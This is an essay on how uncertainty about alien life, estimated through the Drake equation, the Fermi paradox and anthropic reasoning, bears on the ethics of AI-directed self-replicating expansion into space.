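# How uncertainty about alien life bears on the ethics of AI-driven expansion into space

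## What it means to assume an empty universe

AI-driven expansion is the spread of a civilisation through space by AI-directed machines that need no human crew. People who write about it usually ask whether it is feasible, or how much good a civilisation could do with the matter and energy of other stars. Nobody knows whether there is life around any of those stars, but most plans for expansion assume that everything beyond Earth is unoccupied. The ethics of expansion depend heavily on whether that assumption is true, because taking apart a planet is morally different if something lives there.

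Most such plans rely on self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find and send the copies onward. They are also called von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how a machine could copy itself. Even a perfect probe would have limited reach because the expansion of space is accelerating, and beyond a certain distance there are galaxies that even light leaving Earth today will never reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the region that something leaving Earth now could reach or influence the "affectable universe". Its edge is currently about 16 billion light years away. The observable universe, from which light has already had time to arrive, extends nearly three times as far, so astronomers can see many galaxies that no probe will ever reach.

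### Four meanings of "empty"

Suppose a galaxy in the affectable universe has microbes living in the seas of millions of its planets, and nothing more complicated has ever evolved there. Someone who calls this galaxy empty could mean any of four things.

- **It has no life at all.** This is false of the microbe galaxy.
- **It has no sentient life**, meaning nothing that can feel. This is true, as long as microbes feel nothing.
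- **It has no technological civilisation now**, meaning no society able to send signals or craft between stars, whether or not it does so. This is also true.
- **No technological civilisation will arise there or arrive there later.** This is an open question. Earth had only microbes for most of its history, and settlers could come from a neighbouring galaxy.

A lifeless region could still contain technology or sentience, unless machines count as living things. A civilisation could die out and leave working machines behind, some of which might be sentient. Who lives in a region today also doesn't determine who will live there later.

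Distance makes the question about the future more pressing, because life could develop in a galaxy between the time we observe it and the time a probe arrives. Astronomers see a galaxy a billion light years away roughly as it was a billion years ago. A probe that left today at half the speed of light would take more than two billion years to get there, so the evidence used to justify the launch would be over three billion years old when it arrived. Life on Earth took not much longer than that to evolve from microbes to humans.

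### Where the assumption enters the case for expansion

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives the case for expansion in its plainest form. It opens with suns heating "empty rooms" and "our great common endowment of negentropy" (loosely, the usable order in matter and energy) running down. Bostrom then estimates the loss. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, the energy of one star might power 10⁴² computing operations per second. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. At about a century per life, every century of delay forgoes some 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, Bostrom repeats the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each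 star, and the loss still exceeds 10¹³ lives per second.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although this may look like an argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing people do now is likely to delay expansion by more than decades. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years in exchange for a one-percentage-point cut in the risk that expansion never happens. Later writers have followed this emphasis. According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, they mostly use the phrase for value lost through failed or flawed expansion, and seldom for value lost through delay. The argument works on any view, utilitarian or not, that adds up the value in different lives and does not discount lives for coming later, provided that the future lives are worth living.

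The assumption of emptiness does three jobs in this reasoning.

The first is to guarantee that **no one is harmed**. Bostrom counts the lives that settlers would create around each star and subtracts nothing for anyone already there. That is correct if the region has no sentient life now and will still have none when the settlers arrive. Someone who thinks that microbes have moral standing, meaning that they matter for their own sake, needs the stronger premise that there is no life at all.

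The assumption also guarantees that **no one else would use the resources**. Energy goes to waste only if nobody ever uses it. If another civilisation would have filled the same stars with equally good lives a million years later, humanity's absence would waste only a million years of use, not the whole future of those stars. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that the larger the region, the less certain it is that no other civilisation will have colonised significant parts of it first. He gives this as a reason to do the calculation for one supercluster, which is "sufficiently big to make the point", but takes it no further. The same uncertainty affects the trade-off between risk and delay, because if a rival were on its way to the same stars, humanity would lose territory as well as time by waiting ten million years.

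Finally, the assumption implies that **humanity has no one to answer to**. An endowment has owners, and "our" presumably means humanity's. If so, nobody else has a claim to the stars, a right to be consulted about them, or the means to object. This holds only if there are no technological civilisations now or later. They must also be absent from a wider area than the other two implications require, because a civilisation could have a stake in what happens to a galaxy it has never visited.

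A galaxy containing only microbes could be empty in one sense but not in another. If microbes have no moral standing, dismantling their planets harms no one who exists today, and no one there can object. But someone else might still use the resources one day, because the microbes may have descendants who would. If the galaxy also had animals that could suffer but not build anything, dismantling their planets would harm someone, but the animals would not add a rival user or a negotiating partner. An argument that establishes one kind of emptiness can therefore leave the others unsupported, and calling the galaxy empty does not specify which kind a plan relies on.

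### Why AI makes the question practical

All this could stay hypothetical while expansion meant ships full of people. Crews need life support for decades or centuries, and ships that carry it are heavy and slow. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out what happens without the crew. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that already happens in nature, and that people can automate any task they can perform. Self-replicating machines and AI both follow from these assumptions. The rest of the argument is a chain of engineering estimates.

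Armstrong and Sandberg first estimate the mass of the payload, a replicator. They take it to be 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Their precedent is the acorn, which weighs about a gram and is, in effect, a solar-powered machine for building a factory that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a conservative design that the engineer Robert Freitas published in 1980.

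The probe has to stop when it arrives, so it carries a rocket and fuel for braking. The mass of fuel it needs rises steeply with its speed. Dust can also destroy the probe on the way. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a grain of about a billionth of a gram strikes with the energy of a grenade. To be confident that one probe survives, Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 to each galaxy at that speed, or two at lower speeds.

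Power for the launches comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, built with material from Mercury. Robots begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface and use the power to mine rock and throw it into space. Factories there turn about half of the rock into more collectors, which beam energy back to the mines. Each five-year round adds power for the next, so growth is exponential. The robots dismantle the whole planet in just over 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

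Electromagnetic launchers such as coilguns, which push a projectile along with magnetic fields, then fire the probes. The probes head straight for every reachable galaxy without hopping from star to star, since a longer trip requires almost nothing extra except time. In the table of results, launch time is how long the swarm's entire output would have to go into the project.

| Braking method | Probe mass with 30 g payload | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30 g payload | Launch time, 500 t payload |
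|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 t | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 t | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket (cosmic expansion slows the probe) | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six hours in the title are therefore the slowest case for the small payload. On arrival, each replicator would build a swarm of its own and launch probes at the surrounding stars, so two or three generations of machines could occupy nearly every reachable star.

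Armstrong and Sandberg regard their figures for dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest part of the design. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group, the Milky Way's immediate neighbours. A more basic difficulty is that no one has built a replicator. *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025), published on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, describes the von Neumann probe as hypothetical and far beyond present abilities, and points out that no machine built so far can grow as even the simplest bacterium does. The calculation is good evidence that physics permits intergalactic expansion using a modest amount of energy, but much weaker evidence about when anyone could do it.

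The feasibility of expansion also bears on the assumption of emptiness, because if humans could spread between galaxies, other civilisations could already have done so. Armstrong and Sandberg wrote the paper to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why no aliens are in sight when there has been so much time and space for them. Running the same equations backwards, they find that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from about 2.6 million galaxies. Anyone who thinks expansion is feasible must therefore think either that other expanding civilisations are extremely rare or that some may yet arrive. One of several explanations they consider for the silence is that humans are the first or only civilisation, in which case, they write, humanity could spread through "an otherwise empty and value-less universe". Being empty and being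 value-less need separate support. Without other intelligent species, the universe would be empty of other civilisations, but it would be value-less only if nothing short of intelligence mattered, so that even a galaxy of microbes or animals had no value.

In 2013, Armstrong and Sandberg allowed "the next few millennia" for AI and self-replicating machines to appear. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a far shorter timeline. They argue that once AI can replace human researchers, total research effort will grow so fast that a century's worth of technological progress will probably happen within a decade. They think such a period will more likely than not come this century, and may well begin within ten years.

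Physical industry would follow. Human labour limits how fast factories can multiply today. If robots can do nearly all of that labour, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that output could double every few years or even every few months. They do not rule out much faster growth, since fruit flies, which have brains and limbs, can double their total mass in under a week. Solar farms in space could then capture a thousandth of the Sun's output and supply more than a billion times the energy that humanity uses now.

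From there, they argue, settling other stars looks feasible soon after the first industry off Earth. They estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are reachable, and calculate that launching a one-kilogram probe towards each at 99 per cent of light speed would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure is higher, at 24 minutes, mainly because they send 40 probes to each galaxy and allow for energy lost in the collectors and launchers. Either amount of energy is trivial for a civilisation with a Dyson swarm.

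MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that whoever expands into space first could keep what they take indefinitely. No pursuer can overtake a probe that travels at nearly the speed of light, and a settled star system may be easier to defend than to attack. They therefore favour international agreements made well in advance. The rivals they consider are countries and companies on Earth.

One of those companies already combines AI and space settlement in a single business plan. SpaceX, the rocket maker, acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026; Elon Musk founded both. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that June ahead of selling shares to the public, SpaceX writes that AI "accelerates SpaceX's mission to make life multiplanetary". It describes the next step for humanity as a "perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization" that would in time harness the full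 energy of its star. Its nearer-term plans include AI satellites from as early as 2028, a base on the Moon, and an electromagnetic launcher there that works on the same principle as Armstrong and Sandberg's coilguns. Because a prospectus is meant to sell shares, it is better evidence of what the company hopes to do than of what it can do. SpaceX also writes that expansion would ensure that "the light of consciousness will not be tied to a single planet". Read literally, that assumes no other planet has sentient life now.

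## The Drake equation with its uncertainty kept in

The usual tool for estimating how many other civilisations exist is the Drake equation. The radio astronomer Frank Drake devised it in 1961 while planning a meeting on the search for alien signals. It multiplies seven factors:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that are detectable at any one time. The factors are:

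- **R**, the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year
- **fp**, the fraction of stars that have planets
- **ne**, the average number of planets with conditions suitable for life around each of those stars
- **fl**, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins
- **fi**, the fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves
- **fc**, the fraction of intelligent species that develop technology detectable from other stars
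- **L**, the number of years for which such a civilisation stays detectable

The first six factors give the rate at which new civilisations appear. As *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (Prantzos 2013) points out, N is this rate multiplied by how long a civilisation lasts. If a civilisation appears every thousand years and lasts ten thousand, the galaxy has about ten at once. If one appears every million years, with the same lifetime, N is 0.01 and the galaxy has no civilisation 99 per cent of the time.

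In the 1960s, some astronomers put N at a million or more, and others put it below 100. The equation cannot settle such disputes. According to *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026), it can yield almost any number because only three of its factors can be observed. Some writers still make confident guesses about the others. In *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, Bertolami (2025) assumes that each step has at least a one in ten chance of occurring once the previous one has occurred. No observation supports a minimum that high for the origin of life.

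### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

Suppose the galaxy has a billion habitable planets, and the chance of a civilisation on each is either one in a million or one in a trillion, which seem equally likely. At one in a million there are about a thousand civilisations, and at one in a trillion there are almost certainly none. The average is about 500 civilisations, yet the probability that the galaxy has none is about one half.

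Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord built their 2018 paper, *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, on this point. Their toy example has nine factors, each with a best guess of 0.1. Multiplied together, these give each star a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a civilisation, so a galaxy of a hundred billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the probability of none is roughly 4 in 10⁴⁴. If each factor can instead fall anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely, each still averages 0.1 and the expected number of civilisations is still 100, but the probability of none rises to 21 per cent. This is because several factors are sometimes small together, which makes the product tiny. The average stays high only because a few combinations of large values produce thousands of civilisations.

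### Ranges in place of guesses

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord then did the same with the real equation. For every factor except the origin of life, they chose a range and treated each power of ten within it as equally likely. The right-hand column below summarizes current knowledge.

| Factor | Range in the 2018 model | What observation shows |
|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year (R) | 1 to 100 | About 2 to 6 |
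| Fraction with planets (fp) | 0.1 to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Suitable planets per such star (ne) | 0.1 to 1 | Probably 0.1 to 0.2 for Sun-like stars, but disputed |
| Fraction where life begins (fl) | From almost 0 to almost 1, through a rate spread over more than 100 powers of ten | One known case |
| Fraction where intelligence evolves (fi) | 0.001 to 1 | One known case |
| Fraction that become detectable (fc) | 0.01 to 1 | One known case |
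| Years detectable (L) | 100 to 10 billion | About 65 so far, for humanity |

They treated abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, as a chance event that happens at some average rate. Call the rate per cubic metre per year λ, the volume of suitable material on a planet V, and the time available t. Then λVt is the number of times life should start on a typical habitable planet, and the chance that it starts at least once is:

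fl = 1 − e^(−λVt)

If λVt is 1, life begins on 63 per cent of habitable planets. If it is 100, life is practically certain on each of them, and if it is 10⁻²⁰, life begins on one in 10²⁰. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord centred their distribution for λVt on 1, which is fairly optimistic, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

The range is so wide because the rate at which life begins may depend on chemical details that are still unknown. One theory is that life began with self-copying strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Each position in a strand can hold any of four units, so there are about 10³⁰ possible strands of 50 units and 10⁶⁰ of 100 units. Nobody knows how long the shortest self-copying strand is, or how many of the possible sequences would work. A modest error in the assumed length could change the estimated rate by dozens of powers of ten.

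Repeatedly drawing random values from all seven distributions gives a mean of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy and a median of 0.32. There is a 52 per cent probability that N is below one, in which case humanity is probably alone in the galaxy, and a 38 per cent probability that N is below 10⁻¹⁰, low enough for humanity to be alone in the observable universe. Lumina, a modelling-software firm that rebuilt the calculation in an article called *Where is everybody?*, also multiplied the medians of the seven factors, which gave 2,000 civilisations and no chance that humanity is alone.

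Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's second method relies less on their own judgement. They collected published estimates of each factor, drew one at random for each, multiplied them, and repeated the process. This gave a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and 10 per cent that we are alone in the observable universe. But the published estimates are flawed. People who think aliens are vanishingly rare seldom publish a number, which pushes the estimated number of civilisations up, and some of the lowest published figures are placeholders that nobody meant as estimates, which pushes it down. The 10 per cent is little more than a measure of how far the published guesses disagree.

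These probabilities need some adjustment before they apply to expansion, because a probe can reach only the affectable universe, which has about a twenty-fourth of the volume of the observable one. The uncertainty is so wide that this adjustment raises the chance of being alone by only about one percentage point.

Time makes more difference, because N counts only the civilisations that exist at one moment, and a galaxy with none today could produce many later. If N is 0.1 and civilisations last a million years, a new one appears every ten million years, which makes a thousand over the next ten billion. Setting L to ten billion years counts all the civilisations that will arise in that period. With the other ranges unchanged, the chance that the galaxy produces none is then about 44 per cent, compared with a 52 per cent chance that none exist at a given moment. The figures are close because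 most of the chance of being alone comes from the possibility that life almost never starts, and little comes from civilisations being short-lived.

Under the model, there is also about an even chance that life begins on most habitable planets. Someone who accepts the model should therefore take seriously both the possibility that the galaxy has no life beyond Earth and the possibility that it has microbes on billions of planets.

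### What astronomers have measured

Astronomers know the rate of star formation fairly well. *Milky Way Near Twins (MWNeTs)* (2026) puts it at one to three solar masses a year, or two to six stars using Prantzos's conversion of about two stars per solar mass. *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* (2025) extrapolates from hot, young stars near the Sun and gives a lower figure, 0.67 solar masses a year. Both estimates are near the bottom of the 2018 range. Planets are common too, so fp is no longer very uncertain.

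The number of suitable planets is harder to establish. Astronomers usually count rocky planets in the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which a planet with an atmosphere like Earth's could have liquid water on its surface. The Kepler space telescope monitored more than 150,000 stars for four years for the slight dimming that occurs when a planet crosses in front of its star. It was designed to find out how many Sun-like stars have such planets, but published estimates still differ by more than a factor of ten (Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2025, *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult*).

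The Kepler telescope had difficulty detecting Earth-sized planets in Earth-like orbits around Sun-like stars. Most of these stars flicker more than the Sun does, which hides small planets. The telescope's electronics also produced false signals that recurred about every 372 days, close to the length of an Earth-like orbit. More years of observation would have compensated, but in 2013 a second wheel used to keep the telescope steady failed. Researchers therefore have to estimate how common such planets are by extrapolating from planets that are larger or closer to their stars.

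In *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity*, Bergsten, Ciardi and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 10 to 12 per cent of Sun-like stars have an Earth-sized planet in a narrowly defined habitable zone, or 16 to 19 per cent in a broader one. They extrapolated from planets with orbits of up to 100 days and corrected for companion stars that Kepler could not distinguish from its targets. The extra light from these companions makes planets harder to detect. Images of 198 target stars showed such companions around a fifth of them. Nobody has yet found a true twin of Earth around a Sun-like star, according to *Reassessment of Planetary Parameters and Statistical Validation of 187 Kepler Habitable-Zone* (2026). The European Space Agency's PLATO telescope, which will look for rocky planets, is due to launch in 2027 (Gough 2026, *Finding Venus Zone Planets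 with PLATO Will Show Us How Habitable Planets Evolve*).

About two to six new stars form each year, and 10 to 19 per cent of them have suitable planets, if other kinds of star resemble the Sun in this respect. That gives between 0.2 and 1.1 new habitable planets a year, while the middle of the 2018 ranges gives one. Better telescopes will narrow this range, but they will not change the probability that we are alone by much, because even a factor of ten is small compared with the uncertainty about whether anything lives on those planets.

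### Does the range for abiogenesis produce the result?

The substantial chance that we are alone comes largely from uncertainty about abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter. According to Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, this uncertainty is enough by itself. When they set every other factor to the most optimistic published value, they still found a 41 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 32 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Raising the typical rate of abiogenesis by a factor of ten billion made little difference.

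Lumina considers the range implausibly wide. It makes fl nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the model in effect assumes that life starts either almost everywhere or almost nowhere. Lumina's version gives a 48 per cent chance of being alone in the galaxy, four points below the original, and the firm could not find out why. A difference of units would explain the gap, since Lumina's standard deviation of 50 is in natural logarithms, which is only about 22 powers of ten. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) also gives 48 per cent for the galaxy. Its figure for the observable universe is 26 per cent, which a separate argument from humanity's existence cuts to 2.4 per cent.

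The table shows how the results change as the assumed range for abiogenesis narrows. Lumina calculated the galaxy figures in the last three rows. The zeros and the row for 10 powers of ten follow from the ranges in the 2018 model.

| Assumption about the origin of life | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten | 52% | 38% |
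| 22 powers of ten | 48% | 26% |
| 10 powers of ten | About 41% | About 10% |
| Uncertain fraction of planets, averaging 9% | 23% | Practically 0 |
| Exactly 16% of planets | 17% | 0 |
| Every habitable planet | 10% | 0 |

If life begins on at least one habitable planet in 100,000, the model rules out our being alone in the observable universe. Being alone there would require N to be below 10⁻¹⁰. With every other factor at the bottom of its range, N is 10⁻⁵ times fl, so fl would have to be below 10⁻⁵. We could still be alone in the galaxy, though the chance is smaller, because civilisations may be too rare or too brief for two to exist at once even if life begins on every habitable planet.

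But nobody has good grounds for ruling it out. No one has made life from non-living chemicals or found life that arose separately from ours, and setting a minimum of 1 or 10 per cent would be a strong claim about a process that nobody understands. There is equally little evidence for choosing 50 powers of ten rather than 10, so the 38 per cent should carry little weight as a precise figure.

The narrow rows also depend on an unchanged assumption from the 2018 model, that intelligence evolves on at least one in a thousand planets with life, which is also a guess. If the step from microbes to complex cells, or from animals to intelligence, is as improbable as abiogenesis might be, humanity could be alone in the observable universe even if life is common.

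Finding microbes that originated independently on Saturn's moon Titan would resolve much of this uncertainty. Lumina calculated that the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy would drop from 48.5 to 6.6 per cent, partly because moons would join planets as possible homes for life, but mainly because a second origin so close by would nearly rule out the possibility that life almost never starts.

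### What an empty sky adds

These probabilities do not yet account for the fact that nobody has detected any aliens. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord include this silence using Bayes' rule, which shifts probability away from values of N that would make it surprising. The size of the shift depends on what one counts as part of the silence.

| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
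|---|---|---|
| None added | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at any of 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using the energy of a whole galaxy | 66% | 54% |
| No lasting settlement of our part of the Milky Way | 99.6% | 85% |

Radio silence from nearby stars is weak evidence against civilisations elsewhere in the galaxy, because a galaxy with thousands of them could easily have none close to Earth. Spahn and Teufl reach a similar conclusion with a different model, which follows life through four stages on planets in the region around the Sun and accounts for distance and the short time humans have been listening. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median probability that a signal would have reached Earth by now is below 0.42, even if habitable planets are common. If planets typically take as long as Earth did to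 produce a technological species, the median is below 0.06.

The absence of settlers is much stronger evidence. Most estimates of the time needed to settle the whole galaxy are around ten million years, and the galaxy is about ten billion years old. If civilisations tend to spread and stay, even one that arose long ago should have reached the Sun's neighbourhood. The absence of settlers therefore counts heavily against expanding civilisations, which keep spreading and visibly change the space they hold, but much less against quiet civilisations, which do not spread, do not last, or leave no visible mark. The 99.6 per cent figure depends on how likely civilisations are to spread, and it is the least secure number in the table because Lumina could not reproduce the settlement calculation even roughly.

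Sandberg, Drexler and Ord allow that people may be looking for the wrong thing. Settlers might be present but unrecognisable, for example. The probability that we are alone in the galaxy would then be between 52 and 99.6 per cent, and it would be closer to 52 per cent if such a mistake were more likely.

In a blog post also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg argues that an empty sky is mostly evidence that life is rare, rather than that civilisations destroy themselves. Evidence of emptiness lowers estimates of the most uncertain factors most, and the origin of life (fl) is far more uncertain than the lifetime of civilisations (L). In the settlement case, the median for fl falls by a factor of about 10³⁷, while the median for L hardly moves. The empty sky is therefore little reason to think humanity will destroy itself, though it does not show that humanity is safe.

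### What scientists believe

Most scientists who study the question nevertheless think alien life probably exists. In *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life* (Nature Astronomy, 2025), Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues asked astrobiologists whether they agreed that various kinds of life are likely to exist "somewhere in the universe". Of the 521 who answered the question about at least basic life, 86.6 per cent agreed and fewer than 2 per cent disagreed. Agreement fell to 67.4 per cent for organisms much larger and more complex than bacteria, and to 58.2 per cent for intelligence at or above the human level. About 10 per cent disagreed that intelligent life is likely, and the rest were neutral.

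To check whether people become astrobiologists because they already believe in aliens, Vickers and colleagues put the question about basic life to 534 scientists in other fields, and 88.4 per cent agreed. Astrobiologists also do not accept every claim of a discovery. In a later poll, fewer than 7 per cent of them thought that scientists had found signs of life on the planet K2-18b, according to *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life?* (2026).

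These percentages are shares of people and are easy to mistake for probabilities. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's model, before it is updated on the absence of any detected civilisations, gives a 62 per cent chance of at least one other civilisation in the observable universe. Someone who accepted that number could agree that intelligent life is likely to exist elsewhere and still think the Milky Way probably has no other civilisation.

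The reasons behind the consensus are also weak. *Do aliens exist?*, an article about the survey by Vickers, Taylor and McMahon, gives as the main grounds that the universe has a great many habitable environments and that the chance of life arising in each is above zero. But a chance of one in 10³⁰ is also above zero, and at that rate the observable universe, with roughly 10²² stars, would probably have no life except on Earth. Vickers and colleagues themselves warn that agreement based on weak evidence does not justify high confidence, and they settle on moderate confidence, for basic life only.

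Even a firm consensus about microbes would concern only fl, and the number of civilisations also depends on fi, fc and L. Agreement fell most between basic and complex life, so many astrobiologists evidently doubt that basic life leads easily to complex life. Suppose life begins on all of the galaxy's about 100 billion planets, but only one living planet in a trillion ever produces a technological civilisation. The 86.6 per cent would be right about life, but humanity would still probably be the only civilisation the galaxy has ever had.

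## What our own existence and its timing reveal about life elsewhere

Earth, the only habitable planet that humans have examined closely, has life, and that life eventually produced a technological civilisation. People often take this as a sign that the same has happened on many other planets. If they are right, our existence would reduce the largest uncertainty in the Drake equation, which is how often life begins.

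### Is life on Earth evidence that life is common?

The physicist Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, argued that our existence is not evidence that life is common, and explained why with a mousetrap. Suppose a farmer is losing wheat and thinks mice and rats are equally likely to be the main culprits. The farmer sets a trap too small to catch a rat, and catches a mouse. As long as there were a few mice about, the trap would have caught one whichever animal was eating most of the wheat, so the farmer has learned nothing about which is the main culprit.

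People could only have evolved on a planet where life began, so the first planet they examine will have life whether life is common or rare. Under Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. Finding life on our own planet has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Finding life on a second planet, chosen at random, would be strong evidence that life is common, because it would be much more likely if that were true.

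Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, objects that this reasoning would make any known fact useless as evidence. Once a coin has landed heads three times, the probability that it did so is 1 whether or not the coin is fair, yet the three heads are still some evidence of a trick coin. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and they usually address it by asking how probable the result was before it happened. A fair coin had a one in eight chance of landing heads three times, and a two-headed coin was certain to. If the coin was equally likely to be either kind at the start, the probability that it is fair is now one in nine.

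Whitmire applies the same remedy to Earth. Before life began, Earth was more likely to acquire it if abiogenesis is easy than if it is hard, so life's emergence here is evidence that abiogenesis is easy. He compares this to a person's own conception. Suppose your parents had an 85 per cent chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1 per cent chance with it. If you knew nothing else about them, your existence would make it about 99 per cent likely that they were not using contraception.

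*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire 2025) uses the evidence from Earth to estimate how likely it is that life begins quickly. The time that life typically takes to begin depends on chemistry, while the time for which a planet stays habitable depends mostly on its star. Unrelated times are seldom similar. For example, only 38 of about 3,000 known radioactive half-lives are within a factor of ten of one year. Abiogenesis therefore probably takes either much less time than a planet has, in which case Earth was almost sure to acquire life, or much more, in which case Earth's chance was below one in ten. If both possibilities start out equally likely, the fact that Earth has life raises the probability that abiogenesis is quick to more than 91 per cent. The 2022 paper had used the argument about timescales to set the starting probabilities, which all but assumed the conclusion. The 2025 paper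 corrects this.

But Carter's argument does not depend on the evidence being old. Someone who tosses a coin will see the result whether it is heads or tails, but if life had never begun, nobody would have been around to notice. The conception example is closer, since you could not have noticed your own absence. However, it concerns one particular couple, whereas life might have begun on any of a great many planets.

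The disagreement between Whitmire and Carter depends on how one describes the evidence. Suppose the galaxy has a billion habitable planets, and life begins either on all of them or on one in a million. The chance that it begins on one particular planet is a million times higher under the first hypothesis. The chance that it begins on at least one planet is practically 1 under both, because even the second gives about a thousand planets with life. Whitmire's conclusion follows if the evidence is that life began on this planet, whereas Carter's follows if the evidence is only that life began somewhere and that people live where it did.

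### A minimum number of civilisations

Baak and Snoek accept Whitmire's point about old evidence but apply it to the whole observable universe instead of one planet. They ask how many civilisations a model must predict for humanity's existence not to be a fluke.

Let n be the expected number of active technological civilisations in the observable universe, including humanity, under a given model. If civilisations arise independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n), which is 5 per cent when n is 0.051. Baak and Snoek reject any model with a lower n because it would make even one civilisation too improbable.

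In their version of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's model, this limit cuts the share of random draws with fewer than one expected civilisation in the observable universe from 26 to 2.4 per cent. For the Milky Way, the share falls much less, from 48 to 32 per cent. The observable universe has nearly 70 billion times as many stars as the galaxy, so the equivalent limit for the galaxy is only 8 × 10⁻¹³ expected civilisations. A model that predicts one civilisation in every thousand galaxies easily exceeds this limit, while still implying that humanity is alone in the Milky Way.

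An expected count above one does not mean that others exist. Baak and Snoek work through the case where n is exactly 1:

- The chance of no civilisations is e⁻¹, or 36.8 per cent.
- The chance of exactly one is also 36.8 per cent.
- The chance of two or more is the remaining 26.4 per cent.

Humanity exists, so there is at least one civilisation, which had a probability of 63.2 per cent. The chance that there are others is therefore 26.4 divided by 63.2, or 42 per cent, so humanity is more likely than not to be alone even with an expected count of one. The chance that others exist is 23 per cent if n is 0.5, 69 per cent if n is 2, and 92.5 per cent if n is 4. The 97.6 per cent of draws above one is therefore not the probability that others exist, although the two figures are close in this model because most of the surviving draws give enormous numbers of civilisations.

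The limit also depends on how large the universe is. Baak and Snoek argue against basing it on a single galaxy or cluster, because a civilisation has more chances to arise where there are more stars. That reasoning also applies beyond the observable universe, whose edge marks only how far we can see. If the whole universe is a million times larger than the part we can see, the chance of at least one civilisation somewhere is 1 − e^(−1,000,000n), and the limit on n drops to about 5 × 10⁻⁸. If the universe is infinite, any rate above zero will produce civilisations somewhere, and there is no limit. Each of them will find, as humanity does, at least one civilisation in its own observable universe. Nobody knows how large the whole universe is, so the fall to 2.4 per cent is uncertain.

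### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

Someone could still defend the limit by arguing that what matters is a civilisation here, not just somewhere. Whether that is legitimate depends on how people should reason from their own existence. Philosophers have proposed two main rules. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers like you they imply. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you had been drawn at random from all actual observers in some class.

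*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) illustrates SIA with two possible universes, one with 10 civilisations and one with 10 billion. We can extend the example to show how SIA differs from SSA. The two universes are equally probable at first, and every civilisation has the same population. In the sparse universe, all 10 civilisations live near stars like the Sun. The crowded universe also has 10 civilisations near Sun-like stars, and the rest live near red dwarfs, which are smaller, dimmer and much longer-lived.

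| What you know | Odds under SIA | Odds under SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Only that you exist | A billion to one for the crowded universe | Even |
| That you live near a Sun-like star | Even | A billion to one for the sparse universe |

Under SIA, the crowded universe starts with an advantage because it has a billion times as many people you could have been. Learning that your star is Sun-like removes that advantage, since both universes have the same number of people near Sun-like stars. Under SSA, your existence alone is no evidence for either universe, because both were certain to contain someone. But learning that your star is Sun-like favors the sparse universe, because a person drawn at random is certain to live near such a star there and has only a one in a billion chance of doing so in the crowded universe.

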